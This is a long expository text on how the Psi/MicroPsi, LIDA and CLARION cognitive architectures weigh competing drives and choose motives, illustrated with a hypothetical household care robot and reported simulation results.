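The needs all act at once, each with its own weight. Volkmer and Alsabah give avoiding pain a weight of 3, energy a weight of 2, and affiliation, certainty and competence a weight of 1 each. In their simulation, an energy shortfall of 0.3 counts as 0.6 and an affiliation shortfall of 0.7 counts as 0.7, so a lonely agent may look for company while it is somewhat hungry. In the hierarchy proposed by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, by contrast, people attend to higher needs once they have met the lower ones. An agent that worked this way would eat first, and if it never got quite enough food, it would never attend to its higher needs.

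### The parameters of a need

Besides its level, each need has four main settings, which a designer can adjust separately. For the robot's attending drive, they would work as follows:

| Parameter | What it controls | If the designer sets it high |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | How much the need counts against others | Attending wins more conflicts |
| Gain | How far a satisfying event raises the level | One glass of water satisfies the drive for a long time |
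| Loss | How far a frustrating event lowers the level | One complaint from the resident leaves a large shortfall |
| Decay | How fast the level falls by itself | The robot keeps coming back to check |

A designer who wants the robot to check on the resident more often could raise either the weight or the decay. A higher weight makes the robot more likely to interrupt other work for a visit, while a higher decay makes the need return sooner after each visit. If the decay is high enough, the robot wakes the resident every hour.

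Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger suggest that the level of a need falls along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If a need takes eight hours to run down, its level is still about 0.95 after two hours, 0.5 after four and 0.05 after six. The robot would leave the resident almost undisturbed for the first two hours, and the need would then build up quickly. A need whose level has fallen to about a tenth of its range can also produce a continuous pain signal, which lasts until something restores the level.

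Expecting an event can also raise or lower a level, usually by less than the event itself. The effect of a good event depends on how certain it is, how skilled the agent is at profiting from it, and how soon it will come:

anticipated effect = certainty × skill × reward ÷ (1 + discount × time until the event)

If the robot is 90% certain that it will bring water in ten minutes, has a skill of 0.8, expects a reward of 0.5 and discounts at 0.1 per minute, the effect is 0.18. A separate gain for anticipated events then scales this down. Anticipatory rewards give an agent a reason to plan, but the robot can collect one whenever it goes back over the plan, so it could partly satisfy the attending need by thinking about the water without fetching it. Setting the anticipatory gain to zero for that need would prevent this.

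### Urge strength and urgency

The 2019 paper gives one formula for the size of a shortfall and another for the time left to deal with it:

urge = weight × (1 − level)²

urgency = weight × ((k − time left) ÷ k)²

The agent limits each bracketed term to between 0 and 1 before squaring it. The exponent is printed beside the bracket's upper limit, but the sensible reading is that it squares the whole term, since squaring a limit of 1 would have no effect. The constant k sets how long before a deadline urgency begins. With k at 100 minutes, a deadline two hours away produces no urgency.

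With squaring and a weight of 1, a shortfall of 0.1 gives an urge of only 0.01, while a shortfall of 0.8 gives 0.64. The robot can therefore leave a nearly satisfied need alone, but it also stays longer with one that is far below its target. Tidiness now has to reach about 0.44 before the robot switches to attending, which takes 24 minutes instead of 17.5 with the straight-line formula.

Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger keep urgency separate from the strength of an urge because the agent may have only a short time to satisfy even a weak need. A resource may be about to run critically low, or something in the environment may be about to change. The resident's glass might be half full, so the shortfall is moderate, but if the carer who can unlock the kitchen leaves in ten minutes, the robot has to go now. With a single number for both, the robot could not tell this case from severe thirst with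 no deadline. The two signals also have opposite effects on how the agent works, since a strong urge calls for care and urgency calls for speed.

Neither formula includes how long a need has gone unmet. Dörner's motivator would give a small shortfall more weight if it lasted all day, while the 2019 urge stays the same as long as the level does. If the need also has no deadline, neither formula raises its priority over time.

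### From urges to one motive

A motive in MicroPsi is an urge joined to a goal that the agent has learned will satisfy it. For example, thirst is an urge, and it becomes a motive when joined to a remembered puddle. Several motives can be present at once, but only one becomes the intention that directs behaviour. Bach lists four factors in the choice: the relative strength of the urges, the opportunity to act, the expected chance of success, and a selection threshold that makes the current motive harder to replace.

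For the household robot, with k at 100 minutes, the formulas give these values:

| Drive | Urge | Urgency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Tidiness | 0.512 | 0 | 0.512 |
| Attending to the resident | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.06 |

Tidiness wins on urge alone, with more than twice the value of its nearest rival. Attending wins by 1.06 to 0.512 when urgency is added. Adding urgency to urge is an illustration, not MicroPsi's published rule for choosing a motive. Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger do add total urge and total urgency when calculating the agent's arousal, and Volkmer and Alsabah add an urgency term when their agents choose what to do.

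By the same calculation, if the resident had asked for water well in advance and nothing else had changed, attending would overtake tidiness about 49 minutes before the deadline. That leaves ample time to fetch a glass. But the result depends on the weight, which multiplies both the urge and the urgency. If the designer had given attending a weight of 0.3, its sum would be 0.318, below both of the others, and would reach only 0.375 even at the deadline. So urgency can make up for a small shortfall but not for a low weight.

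Expected success can reverse the choice too. Suppose the robot expects tidying to work 95% of the time, but has recently spilled water and puts its chances of delivering a glass at 40%. Multiplying the sums by these figures gives 0.486 for tidiness and 0.424 for attending, so the robot goes back to the newspapers. It would choose attending only if it rated its chances of delivering the glass above about 46%. Calling someone would be sensible here, but the robot can do so only if it has learned that calling for help also serves the attending need.

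Volkmer and Alsabah use a fuller version of the same idea. For each plan, their agents multiply each need by how much the plan should satisfy it, add up the results, add an urgency term, and multiply the total by a competence score. That score is the average of the plan's estimated chance of success and the agent's current competence. Their "urgency" is closer to Bach's "opportunity" than to time running out. For example, if an agent finds food while exploring, its plan for collecting food gets a boost, and it may stop exploring even though its need for certainty is greater than its hunger.

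Taking opportunity into account when choosing a motive makes behaviour more efficient, since a robot already passing the kitchen can fetch the water on its way. In the household, though, this would favour tidiness most of the time, because something within reach is nearly always out of place.

### The selection threshold

The threshold is there to prevent dithering, which Volkmer and Alsabah call "motive fluttering". In their simulation, a rival motive has to beat the current one by 0.02, and they found that this margin was enough to stop the fluttering.

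Suppose the household robot is already tidying and its threshold is 0.6, which is far larger than Volkmer and Alsabah's and chosen only to make the effect visible. Tidiness now scores 0.512 + 0.6, or 1.112. Attending to the resident scores 1.06, so the robot goes on tidying even though its motive to attend is about twice as strong.

Tidying raises the level by 0.01 a minute, which weakens the urge to tidy, while the resident's deadline gets closer. After a little under two minutes, the urge to attend to the resident exceeds the urge to tidy, even with the bonus. The resident still has about eight minutes, which may be enough. With a threshold above about 0.86, however, the robot would tidy until the deadline had passed. The threshold can therefore prevent dithering at one setting and cause domination at another, and it would be hard to tell 0.6 from 0.86 by watching the robot on a quiet day.

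### How modulators change the choice

In MicroPsi, the threshold can change. It is one of the modulators, which are settings that adjust how the agent thinks and acts to suit its situation. Mikeda and Goertzel, who adapted the scheme for chatbots, say that needs determine what an agent pursues and modulators determine how. The 2019 model has six modulators. One is valence, the balance of pleasure and pain. Another, called dominance, sets whether the agent approaches or retreats from the thing it is attending to, not whether one drive dominates the rest. The other four affect arbitration more directly.

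**Arousal** rises with the combined strength and urgency of all the needs, and makes the agent act faster and react more strongly. Several urges together count for less than their sum, because each additional one closes only part of the remaining gap to a limit. If urges combine this way, the robot's combined urge is about 0.63 and its combined urgency about 0.84. In the paper, arousal is the sum of these two values minus 1, which here is 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without the resident's deadline it would be −0.21. Higher arousal makes the robot quicker to act on whichever drive is ahead, without favouring any one drive.

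**Resolution level** is the amount of detail the agent considers. It rises with the urge behind the current goal and falls with that goal's urgency. The robot therefore tidies carefully (urge 0.512, no deadline) but fetches water quickly and with less attention to detail (urge 0.25, urgency 0.81). This saves the resident time, but the robot is least careful when it carries a full glass past someone unsteady on their feet.

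**Focus** is the modulator that sets the selection threshold. It rises with the strength and urgency of the current goal and falls when general competence is low. A robot that keeps failing at a task therefore becomes easier to distract, which is useful if it has spent ten minutes pulling at a stuck cupboard door. In Mikeda and Goertzel's version for chatbots, focus also sets how confident the agent must be before it asserts something.

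**Securing rate**, which the 2019 paper calls exteroception, is how often the agent checks its surroundings. It falls when the leading motive is strong or urgent, and rises when the agent is uncertain or has low competence. A robot with a strong motive to tidy checks less often, so it may be slow to notice a request from the resident. Until it does, the level of its attending need is out of date, and the robot will compare the wrong numbers even if its selection rule is perfect.

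These settings can all push behavior in the same direction. Dörner and colleagues open their account of Psi with an episode in which it is thirsty, can't remember the way to water, and tries one thing after another. It ends up under falling rocks in a place it already knew was dangerous. It still had that knowledge, but under the pressure of thirst it didn't take the danger into account. They mean this as a realistic picture of stress, and it is convincing as psychology. For a machine that works around people, it is a reason to prevent the modulators from affecting certain safety checks.

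### A possible feedback loop

Focus has a second job in the 2019 implementation. It also multiplies the pleasure and pain signals of whichever need the agent is currently serving. Together with the threshold, this could produce a loop:

1. Tidiness becomes the active motive while its urge is strong.
2. The strong urge raises focus.
3. Higher focus raises the threshold, so rivals find it harder to take over.
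4. It also increases the pleasure from each object the robot puts away.
5. The robot learns from that pleasure, and the link between tidying and reward gets stronger.

Tidying normally weakens the loop, because it raises the level of tidiness, which lowers the urge and with it the focus. In a house that stays tidy, the threshold should come down before anything else suffers. But if people undo the work as fast as the robot does it, the urge stays high while the robot keeps succeeding. These successes also raise the robot's competence, so there is less to hold focus down. This is an inference from the published rules, not an observed result, and the size of the effect would depend on how strongly a designer let focus affect each signal. Letting focus raise the threshold but not the pleasure would break one of the two links.

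### Personality as a set of weights

Bach also uses the settings to model human personality. Psychologists often describe people on five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bach proposes that these differences come mainly from motivation, so changing the numbers attached to a few social and cognitive needs should produce agents with different personalities.

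In the 2019 version, an agreeable agent has a high weight and a high loss for affiliation, with a low weight and gain for competence, so rejection greatly increases its need for affiliation and winning an argument does little to satisfy its need for competence. An open agent has high weights and gains for competence, uncertainty reduction and aesthetics. High losses for competence, affiliation and uncertainty reduction make an agent neurotic, because each setback leaves a large shortfall. The settings for each trait have changed over the years. For conscientiousness, the 2012 paper combined strong losses with weak gains for competence and certainty, and Bach's 2016 lectures added a high selection threshold.

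Most buyers would want a conscientious household robot, but the high threshold for switching motives that makes a robot thorough also makes it hard to interrupt. It finishes what it has started, even when someone needs it elsewhere. An open robot would explore more, and a very agreeable one might keep seeking the resident's approval. Personality in this model is a standing bias in how the robot chooses between drives, so giving it a pleasant character also changes which drive is most likely to crowd out the others.

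The mapping from settings to traits is plausible, but Bach mostly constructed it by picking settings that ought to produce a trait and explaining why they should. In 2012 he described the model as restricted to simple simulations with several agents, and planned to compare it with people solving problems.

### What the simulations have tested

Researchers have run Psi and MicroPsi agents in various virtual settings. Bach lists exploring agents, simulated evolution and robot control for the first version of MicroPsi, and the game Minecraft as an optional world for the second. Researchers have mostly tested whether the agents are workable or resemble people. In *PSI plays "island"*, Detje compared the theory with human behaviour in the island world. Resemblance to people is a reasonable test for a psychological theory, but people neglect their needs too, so a good match would not show that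 the drives stay in balance.

Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger tested their 2019 model on videos of actors. They marked the moments when a character expected something, succeeded, failed or was rejected, fed these events to the model, and displayed the resulting needs and modulators in real time. The model produced plausible emotional dynamics, but they acknowledge that this is not enough to show that the model is psychologically correct. The test also did not cover arbitration, because the actors had already chosen what to do.

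Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation did require agents to choose. The agents lived on a map of hexagonal tiles, where they could explore, gather food, exchange information, heal one another or attack. Volkmer and Alsabah ran three scenarios nine times each, one with a single group and two with rival groups.

In the single-group scenario, some agents began with every need satisfied except competence. They attacked their neighbours, because a successful attack brought more competence than anything else they could do and no other need was pressing enough to compete. Pursuing competence is harmless in moderation, but as the agents' only unmet need it decided what they did, and nothing limited how they pursued it.

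Their other needs then changed the agents' behavior. Attacking a group member lowered affiliation, and victims who fought back caused pain, so the agents soon switched to healing the injured, which restored affiliation. Violence became rare after the opening phase. Psi theory predicts this balancing, but it worked only after agents had been injured, whereas a prohibition in Soar would have ruled out the first attack.

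The correction also depended on who the victim was. When Volkmer and Alsabah added a hostile second group, the agents redirected most of their attacks towards it, because hurting an outsider reduced their affiliation less. There were more attacks than in the single-group scenario, though the two groups still left each other alone most of the time. The need for affiliation restrained the agents only to the extent that the simulation penalized the harm they did.

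Once the early fighting was over, the agents settled into pairs. Two friends would stay near a source of food and repeatedly swap information about the map, since this served affiliation, certainty and competence together. When one got hungry, they stopped, ate, and resumed. Hunger could interrupt even a very rewarding activity, because its tank kept leaking and food carried twice the weight. An agent that approached a pair and was repeatedly rejected lost certainty and competence, and could end up attacking the pair. Volkmer and Alsabah chose many of the settings by trial and error and expect other values to produce different behaviour.

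## LIDA: feelings compete for attention before actions are chosen

MicroPsi compares all of its urges before it picks a motive. In LIDA, parts of the situation compete for the agent's attention before it chooses an action. Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA from IDA, a software agent that found new jobs for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. IDA had drives built into the mechanism that chose its actions. LIDA (the L stands for "learning") replaces those drives with feelings.

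### Why Franklin chose feelings

Franklin and Ramamurthy, in *Motivations, Values and Emotions*, argue that every autonomous agent needs some built-in motivation, because without it the agent would have no basis for deciding what to do next. A bacterium's motivation is purely mechanical. It tumbles less and swims forward more as the nutrient concentration rises. The designer of an artificial agent can build drives into the mechanism that selects actions, as Pattie Maes did in 1989, or combine the agent's values into a utility function. Franklin and Ramamurthy prefer to motivate agents with feelings, such as hunger, pain and tiredness. They class emotions as feelings about something in particular, such as shame about an act or anger at someone.

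They mainly argue that feelings provide a "common currency" for choosing quickly and flexibly. If the household robot felt uneasy about both its battery and the resident's thirst, it could compare the two feelings without a special rule for that pair. A feeling is also part of what the agent perceives, so it affects memory, attention and learning as well as the final choice. McCauley and Franklin, in *An Architecture for Emotion*, had already suggested that emotions might be the key to rational behaviour in autonomous agents.

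A badly set feeling distorts several stages at once. A robot with too strong a feeling about mess would notice clutter more readily, recall more of it, and be more likely to choose tidying. Whether a feeling subsides depends on what activates it. For example, unease triggered by a low battery reading fades as the robot charges, but unease triggered by seeing things on the floor lasts as long as any are in view.

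### One cognitive cycle

LIDA is based on global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously. Coalitions of these processes compete for a shared workspace. The winning coalition's content goes out to all the other processes, and this broadcast recruits the ones that can help with the situation. In LIDA, calling that content "conscious" means only that it is available throughout the system.

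Franklin and Ramamurthy illustrate the cycle with a boy who steps out of a classroom and sees a bully named Paul coming down the hall. Their nine steps reduce to six:

1. **Perceive.** The sight of Paul activates nodes for Paul, for bullies and for fear, so the feeling is already part of the percept.
2. **Recall.** These nodes bring back the boy's last encounter with Paul, including the fear and the pain.
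3. **Compete.** Attention codelets, which are small programs that each watch for one kind of content, gather what they find into coalitions. Strong feelings improve a coalition's chances.
4. **Broadcast.** The coalition about Paul wins, and LIDA sends its content to almost every module. The memory modules learn from it.
5. **Recruit.** Each stored action has a context in which it applies and an expected result. Actions whose context includes a bully and fear now become candidates, and one of them is stepping back into the classroom.
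6. **Select and act.** LIDA picks that candidate and the boy steps back. A new codelet then watches for the result.

*A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues) estimates that a cycle takes 200 to 500 milliseconds in humans. Because cycles overlap, five to ten can begin every second.

The coalition with the highest activation wins. A coalition's activation depends on how active its contents are, how well they match what its codelet watches for, and how successful that codelet has been. After a very strong coalition wins, every codelet briefly gives its new coalitions less activation.

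LIDA holds a competition for attention when the coalitions' combined activation is high enough, or when too much time has passed without a new coalition or a broadcast. It also holds one as soon as a single coalition arrives with activation above a threshold, and that coalition wins. A coalition containing a strong feeling can therefore win before a codelet has finished assembling a rival.

### Maes's behaviour network

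The candidates then enter a second competition, which LIDA runs with an enhanced version of Maes's behaviour network. Each node in the network is a behaviour with preconditions and results, and activation spreads between nodes along three kinds of link:

| Link | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | A behaviour strengthens those it makes possible | Filling a glass strengthens carrying it |
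| Predecessor | A behaviour strengthens those that would meet its own preconditions | Filling a glass strengthens going to the kitchen |
| Conflictor | A behaviour inhibits those that would undo its preconditions | Filling a glass inhibits picking up newspapers, which would occupy the gripper |

Maes's original network took activation from the situation and from the agent's built-in drives. *LIDA* (Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2007) lists four sources for its version: the environment, feelings and emotions, internal states, and activation the behaviours already have. To be selected, a behaviour must be possible now, have activation above a threshold, and have at least as much activation as any other eligible behaviour.

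Suppose the robot feels concern for the resident. The feeling activates carrying the glass, but the robot can't do that yet because there is no full glass. Activation passes back along the predecessor links to filling the glass and then to going to the kitchen, which the robot can do immediately. The network produces a sequence of steps without a separate planner. Tyrrell later found weaknesses in Maes's network when he tested it on a simulated animal with many needs.

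If no behaviour reaches the threshold, LIDA gradually lowers it. Suppose the threshold starts at 1.0 and each reduction takes off 10% of its current value. A behaviour with an activation of 0.7 could then be selected after four reductions, and one with 0.3 after twelve. This keeps the robot from standing idle when all its motives are weak, but it also means that a weakly supported action will eventually go ahead if the robot can't do anything better. Soar would treat a lack of suitable options as an impasse and could respond by asking for help. In LIDA, a designer who wants the robot to wait or ask for help would have to include those as behaviours and make sure they get enough activation.

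### What happens when attention comes first

Franklin and colleagues argue that the first competition is needed because an agent's surroundings usually contain too much to deal with at once. Cochrane, in *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*, argues that in creatures like us, pleasant and unpleasant feelings similarly settle much of the competition between motivations by directing attention. But a drive that captures attention can win before the agent has weighed the others.

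Suppose the robot is clearing the table when the resident asks for water. If all goes well, the request activates nodes for the resident, water and concern. A codelet gathers them into a coalition, which beats the one about the newspapers in the competition for attention. The broadcast recruits behaviours for going to the kitchen and filling a glass. These join the tidying behaviours already in the network, and the robot sets off for the kitchen because concern for the resident is the stronger feeling.

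Suppose a stack of plates slides off the table just as the resident asks for water. Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues observe in *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents* that the brightest, loudest or most urgent content often wins the workspace. The crash wins, and its broadcast recruits behaviours for picking up plates. The request stays in the robot's model of the situation for tens of seconds and then decays. Since no broadcast included it, no behaviour for fetching water enters the network, which correctly picks the best of several ways to tidy. The robot won't remember the request later either, because LIDA learns from broadcasts.

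A MicroPsi robot could miss the request too, but its attending need would still take part in the next choice, at its last recorded level. In LIDA, a need that hasn't won attention recently may have no candidate behaviour, so a designer who looked only at the competition between behaviours would find nothing wrong.

One LIDA experiment shows how a strong event can hide a weaker one that follows it. People who watch a rapid stream of digits for two letters usually miss the second letter if it comes soon after the first with a digit in between. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. Franklin's group reproduced it by assuming that attention draws on a resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recover. The robot could miss a brief cry during a gap that short, but not a request that the resident repeats.

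Several features of LIDA make a missed request less likely. A coalition can hold more than one thing, so the plates and the request could win together. Behaviours from earlier broadcasts stay in the network until they decay, so tidying may have to compete with a trip to the kitchen that the robot considered a moment ago. At five cycles a second, the robot also has 3,000 chances to notice the request in the ten minutes before the resident needs the water. But those chances are not independent, because the strongest coalition always wins. If the request stays slightly weaker than the clutter, it can lose in all 3,000 cycles.

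Winning also makes further wins easier. LIDA strengthens a codelet whenever its coalition wins, and each act of tidying creates a codelet to bring the result to attention. LIDA limits this build-up by weakening whatever it does not reinforce. This decay can also weaken a learned codelet that watches for a rare but important event, such as the resident falling.

### Alarms

McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents*, describe four motivational capacities in LIDA, which operate over a range of time scales:

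| Capacity | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Trigger a reaction before the agent attends to a danger | Stopping when someone steps in front of the wheels |
| Appraisal | Relates an event to the agent's goals and its ability to cope | Registering a spilled glass as a setback it can deal with |
| Appetence and aversion | Draw the agent towards some things and away from others | Approaching the charger and avoiding the stairs |
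| Deliberation and planning | Work through options before acting | Deciding whether to charge before fetching water |

Alarms, the fastest of the four, bypass the competition for attention. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes and turns the wheel before he becomes aware of a car swerving in front of him. When recognition memory identifies an event as an alarm, LIDA sends it straight to the memory for actions without a broadcast. The matching action enters the behaviour network with high activation and immediately triggers a selection.

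This keeps the robot from missing the most dangerous events. If the resident falls while the robot is busy with the plates, an alarm can stop it at once. But the robot can still miss a quiet request for water, unless the designer has made such requests trigger an alarm too. If the designer did that for every need, the alarms would compete with one another, and the robot would again have to choose between drives, with less information than before.

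An alarm also removes a chance to catch a mistake, because it skips the broadcast that lets the rest of the system process the situation. The robot acts on its first interpretation, so if it mistakes a dropped coat for a fallen person, it might swerve while carrying hot tea. LIDA is also meant to learn new alarms from experience, so the robot could wrongly learn to treat clutter as an alarm. Tidying would then no longer have to compete for attention before the robot acted.

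### Proposals and objections

Deliberate choice in LIDA is much slower and takes many cycles. It follows the psychologist William James's idea that people carry out any action they think of unless an opposing thought stops them. One process proposes an option, others object to it or support it, and a timer runs while the option is unopposed.

In Franklin and colleagues' example, a thirsty agent thinks of having a beer, which starts a timer. The objection that it is too early for a beer stops the timer, and the thought that it isn't that early restarts it. Another process may then propose water, which gets its own timer. If a timer runs out without a further objection, the option becomes a goal, and LIDA recruits behaviours to achieve it.

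The procedure lets the robot reconsider before it acts. Suppose it proposes clearing the bedside table. An objection that the items there are medicines would stop the timer, and the robot could tidy something else. But if the objection doesn't win attention before the timer runs out, the robot clears the table anyway. A strong feeling about mess can therefore both produce the proposal and keep the objection out of attention. A longer timer would help, and a designer could reserve it for actions that are hard to undo, but the objection would still have to win attention before time ran out.

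Kronsted and colleagues add long-term intentions to this scheme. They point out that a person who loves cheesesteaks would choose one every time they were hungry if they could not hold to an aim such as competing in a triathlon. The agent's story about itself also supplies some of the supporters and objectors. In the robot, a long-term intention to keep the resident comfortable could object to tidying that interferes with her care.

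Such a story can also entrench a drive. Kronsted and colleagues describe how someone who sees themselves as a tragic victim pays more attention to bad experiences, which then confirm the story. Similarly, a robot whose story is that it keeps the house in order might find a supporter for every proposal to tidy, and each clean room would strengthen the story.

### Moral decisions

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen propose that LIDA could make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for other decisions. They distinguish top-down approaches to building moral agents, in which designers start from rules or a theory, such as the Ten Commandments or utilitarianism, from bottom-up approaches, in which the agent acquires its values through learning or something like evolution. They think a capable agent will need both, and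 use LIDA to show how feelings, rules and virtues could all influence one decision.

In the household, a learned feeling of concern might send the robot to the resident within a single cycle. A privacy rule might come up more slowly, during deliberation, as an objection to entering the bedroom. Wallach and colleagues' practical aim is for such an agent to take in as much ethically relevant information as possible in the time available. They don't expect it to follow any ethical theory perfectly.

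This is a reasonable aim, but it makes the privacy rule weaker than a prohibition in Soar, which applies whenever its conditions match. In LIDA, something has to activate the rule and bring it to attention, and Wallach and colleagues list how this happens among the questions their model must answer. A rule that works as an objection can therefore fail in the same way as the objection about the medicines. Wallach and colleagues allow that some duties could work as quick reactions, which would suit rules that must hold even when the robot is busy.

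They also anticipate criticism from people such as the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argues that a moral agent has to appreciate the tension between its own interests and the needs of others, and that this ability will be extremely hard to build. LIDA's common currency lets the robot compare the strength of its own need to recharge with that of the resident's thirst, but the comparison does not establish which ought to count for more.

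### What exists in software

Much of this design is not yet in working code. In their tutorial, Franklin and colleagues list the global workspace, the memory for actions and action selection as fully implemented, and attention codelets and learning as partly implemented. They list emotions and appraisal, alarms and deliberate choice as not yet implemented. Some individual agents have partial moral decision making, but the general software framework has none. The framework therefore has both competitions but lacks the feelings that are supposed to motivate the agent and the alarms that are supposed to bypass attention.

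One test agent used a separate motivational extension to learn to associate signals with a reward, and later revised what it had learned. This tested how an agent values rewards, but not how it balances several drives. The other LIDA agents mostly reproduce laboratory experiments. One presses a button when a light turns green, with an average cycle of 283 milliseconds. Another reports which side of a screen a target appears on, taking 360 milliseconds when a cue has just appeared on the same side and 380 when the cue was on the other side. These times are similar to people's, which supports LIDA's account of attention. But each agent has only one task, so neither could neglect one need while serving another.

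*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses competition and broadcasting similar to LIDA's, but without feelings, for health monitoring in language-model agents. It presents this as an engineering technique, not a model of the mind.

IDA remains the family's main practical success. The Navy tested and accepted it, and a commercial firm was to adapt it for the web. But its designers wrote all of its knowledge by hand, it did not learn, and it chose its actions using built-in drives, which LIDA no longer has.

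## CLARION and OpenCog: goals scored against many drives at once

CLARION keeps the built-in drives that LIDA gave up, but puts a layer of goals between those drives and the agent's actions. In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), Ron Sun treats drives as implicit, meaning the agent cannot readily inspect or report them. The agent generates explicit goals from its drives as situations arise. OpenCog's motivational systems also score options against several drives at once. A robot built either way can choose an action that serves a weak drive along with a strong one, but its designer has to decide what happens when an option serves one drive and harms another.

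### Drive strength in CLARION

In *Emotion*, Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2015) divide CLARION into four subsystems. One controls action, one holds general knowledge, one contains the drives, and a metacognitive subsystem supervises the other three. Each subsystem has an implicit level made of neural networks and an explicit level made of symbols, such as rules.

The primary drives are largely built in. They include food, water and sleep, and also social and mental drives such as fairness, honour and curiosity. An agent can acquire further drives through conditioning or instruction, so an owner could give the household robot a tidiness drive by telling it to keep the rooms in order. CLARION calculates the strength of each drive, its equivalent of an urge, as

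drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The gain is the drive's weight. In the full version, it is the product of three gains: one shared by all drives, one shared by drives of the same type (approach or avoidance), and one for the individual drive. The stimulus is how relevant the current situation is to the drive, the deficit is the shortfall, and the baseline is the strength the drive always has. With a stimulus of 1 and a baseline of 0, the formula is the same as the simple one for an urge, so the robot's drives have strengths of 0.40 for charge, 0.64 for tidiness and 0.50 for attending to the resident.

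Multiplying the stimulus by the deficit makes the robot respond to what is around it. It has a strong drive to tidy in a messy room but not in a clean one, even if the rest of the house is a mess. The multiplication can also make the robot overlook a need that is out of sight. If the resident is in another room and the stimulus for attending to her drops to 0.1, the strength of that drive is only 0.05, even though she is still just as thirsty.

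For some drives, Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, use a formula that limits this effect. Their example for food is

hunger = 0.95 × the larger of (0.30 × deficit) and (stimulus × deficit)

A starving agent with no food in sight has a hunger of 0.285 instead of zero, so it still has some reason to look for food. A designer could give the attending drive a similar minimum. With a gain of 1 and a deficit of 0.5, the drive's strength could not fall below 0.15, however far away the resident was.

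The baseline also protects a drive, but it keeps the drive active after the need is met. In the same set of examples, the drive for affiliation is 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20, so its strength is 0.20 even when the agent has all the company it needs. A robot with this drive and nothing else to do would keep seeking out the resident, even while she was asleep.

It is also unclear whether the deficit falls when the agent succeeds. Sun and colleagues define it both as a perceived shortfall and as the individual's standing sensitivity to that drive, which would be more like a personality trait. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, treat it as a predisposition and add a separate satiation rule that shrinks the deficit in proportion to the time the agent has spent on a task that satisfies the drive.

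Satiation by time would help in a house where people undo the robot's work. The tidiness drive would weaken after an hour of tidying even if the rooms were as messy as at the start, and another drive could take over. But if the robot spent twenty minutes failing to open a bottle of water, its drive to help the resident might weaken too. Gomez and Sun allow the rate of satiation to depend on how much satisfaction the agent received, which would prevent this. The tidiness drive would then stay strong again in a house that never gets tidy.

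Gomez and Sun used the rule to simulate an experiment in which people watched a video and then took memory tests. Those who had to ignore words on the screen later scored slightly lower than the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the simulation, this group's drive for achievement faded faster (a rate of 0.54 against 0.36), so its members used explicit control less on the memory tests. The simulation models one drive wearing off; Gomez and Sun mention that the simulated people had other drives, but these played no important part.

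### Why one goal can serve several drives

CLARION scores each possible goal by adding up the support it gets from all the drives:

goal strength = sum over drives of (relevance × drive strength)

Relevance measures how well the goal serves a particular drive in the current situation. Suppose the household robot is considering four goals:

| Goal | Relevance to charge (0.40) | Relevance to tidiness (0.64) | Relevance to attending (0.50) | Goal strength |
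|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Fetch water | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Take dirty glasses to the kitchen and bring back water | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Dock at the charger | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Taking the glasses to the kitchen gets the highest score because it serves two drives, although it is not the best way to tidy and is a slightly slower way to fetch water. The resident gets her water even though tidiness is the strongest drive.

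Wilson and colleagues call this method "balance-of-interests" and prefer it to a winner-take-all version, in which the agent adopts whichever goal best serves its strongest drive. Under winner-take-all, tidiness would be the strongest drive at 0.64, so the robot would clear the table while the resident waited. The balance-of-interests version also gives the current goal a bonus, which acts as a selection threshold.

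CLARION then picks a goal at random, with better odds for stronger goals. The chance of each is proportional to

exp(goal strength ÷ temperature)

At a temperature of 0.1, the robot chooses the combined trip about 60% of the time, clearing the table 27%, fetching water 8% and docking 5%. At a temperature of 0.8, the figures are 29%, 27%, 23% and 21%, so the drives hardly affect the choice. Temperature involves the same trade-off as noise in ACT-R. At a very low temperature, the robot nearly always chooses the top goal, and a drive that never supports that goal goes unsatisfied.

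The sum has no clear way to count the harm a goal does to a drive. Sun and colleagues define relevance as the support a drive gives to a goal, and Wilson and colleagues define it as how well the goal has addressed the drive in the past. Sweeping the hall while the resident is trying to walk through it does nothing for the attending drive, so its relevance to that drive is 0, the same as if the hall were empty. A designer could allow negative values, but the harm would still be only one term in the sum, and a strong enough tidiness drive could outweigh it.

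### CLARION's supervisor

The metacognitive subsystem chooses the goal and can intervene in most of what the agent does. It produces the reward signals the agent learns from, filters what the other subsystems receive, blocks or enables kinds of action, interrupts work in progress and adjusts settings such as the temperature. It can also change the gains on the drives. If the robot had been tidying all morning, the subsystem could lower the gain on tidiness until another goal won.

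To do that, it would first have to detect the problem. Wilson and colleagues describe a buffer that records the current state, the current goal, the settings and how well the other subsystems are performing. A robot that is tidying efficiently would show no problem on those measures. The designer would have to add a record of how long each need had been outside its acceptable range, and a rule for acting on that record.

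The filter could make the problem worse because it depends partly on the current goal and drives. While the robot is tidying, the filter might enhance input about objects on the floor and suppress voices, so the robot could miss the resident's request, as it could in LIDA.

Explicit prohibitions are also weaker in CLARION's action subsystem than in Soar. The implicit and explicit levels each propose an action, and the subsystem picks one at random, with probabilities that the supervisor can set. If it picks the explicit proposal 90% of the time, a rule against moving the resident's medicines has no effect on the other 10% of choices. Over twenty choices, there is an 88% chance that at least one would bypass the rule. The implicit level might have learned to leave the medicines alone, but this isn't guaranteed.

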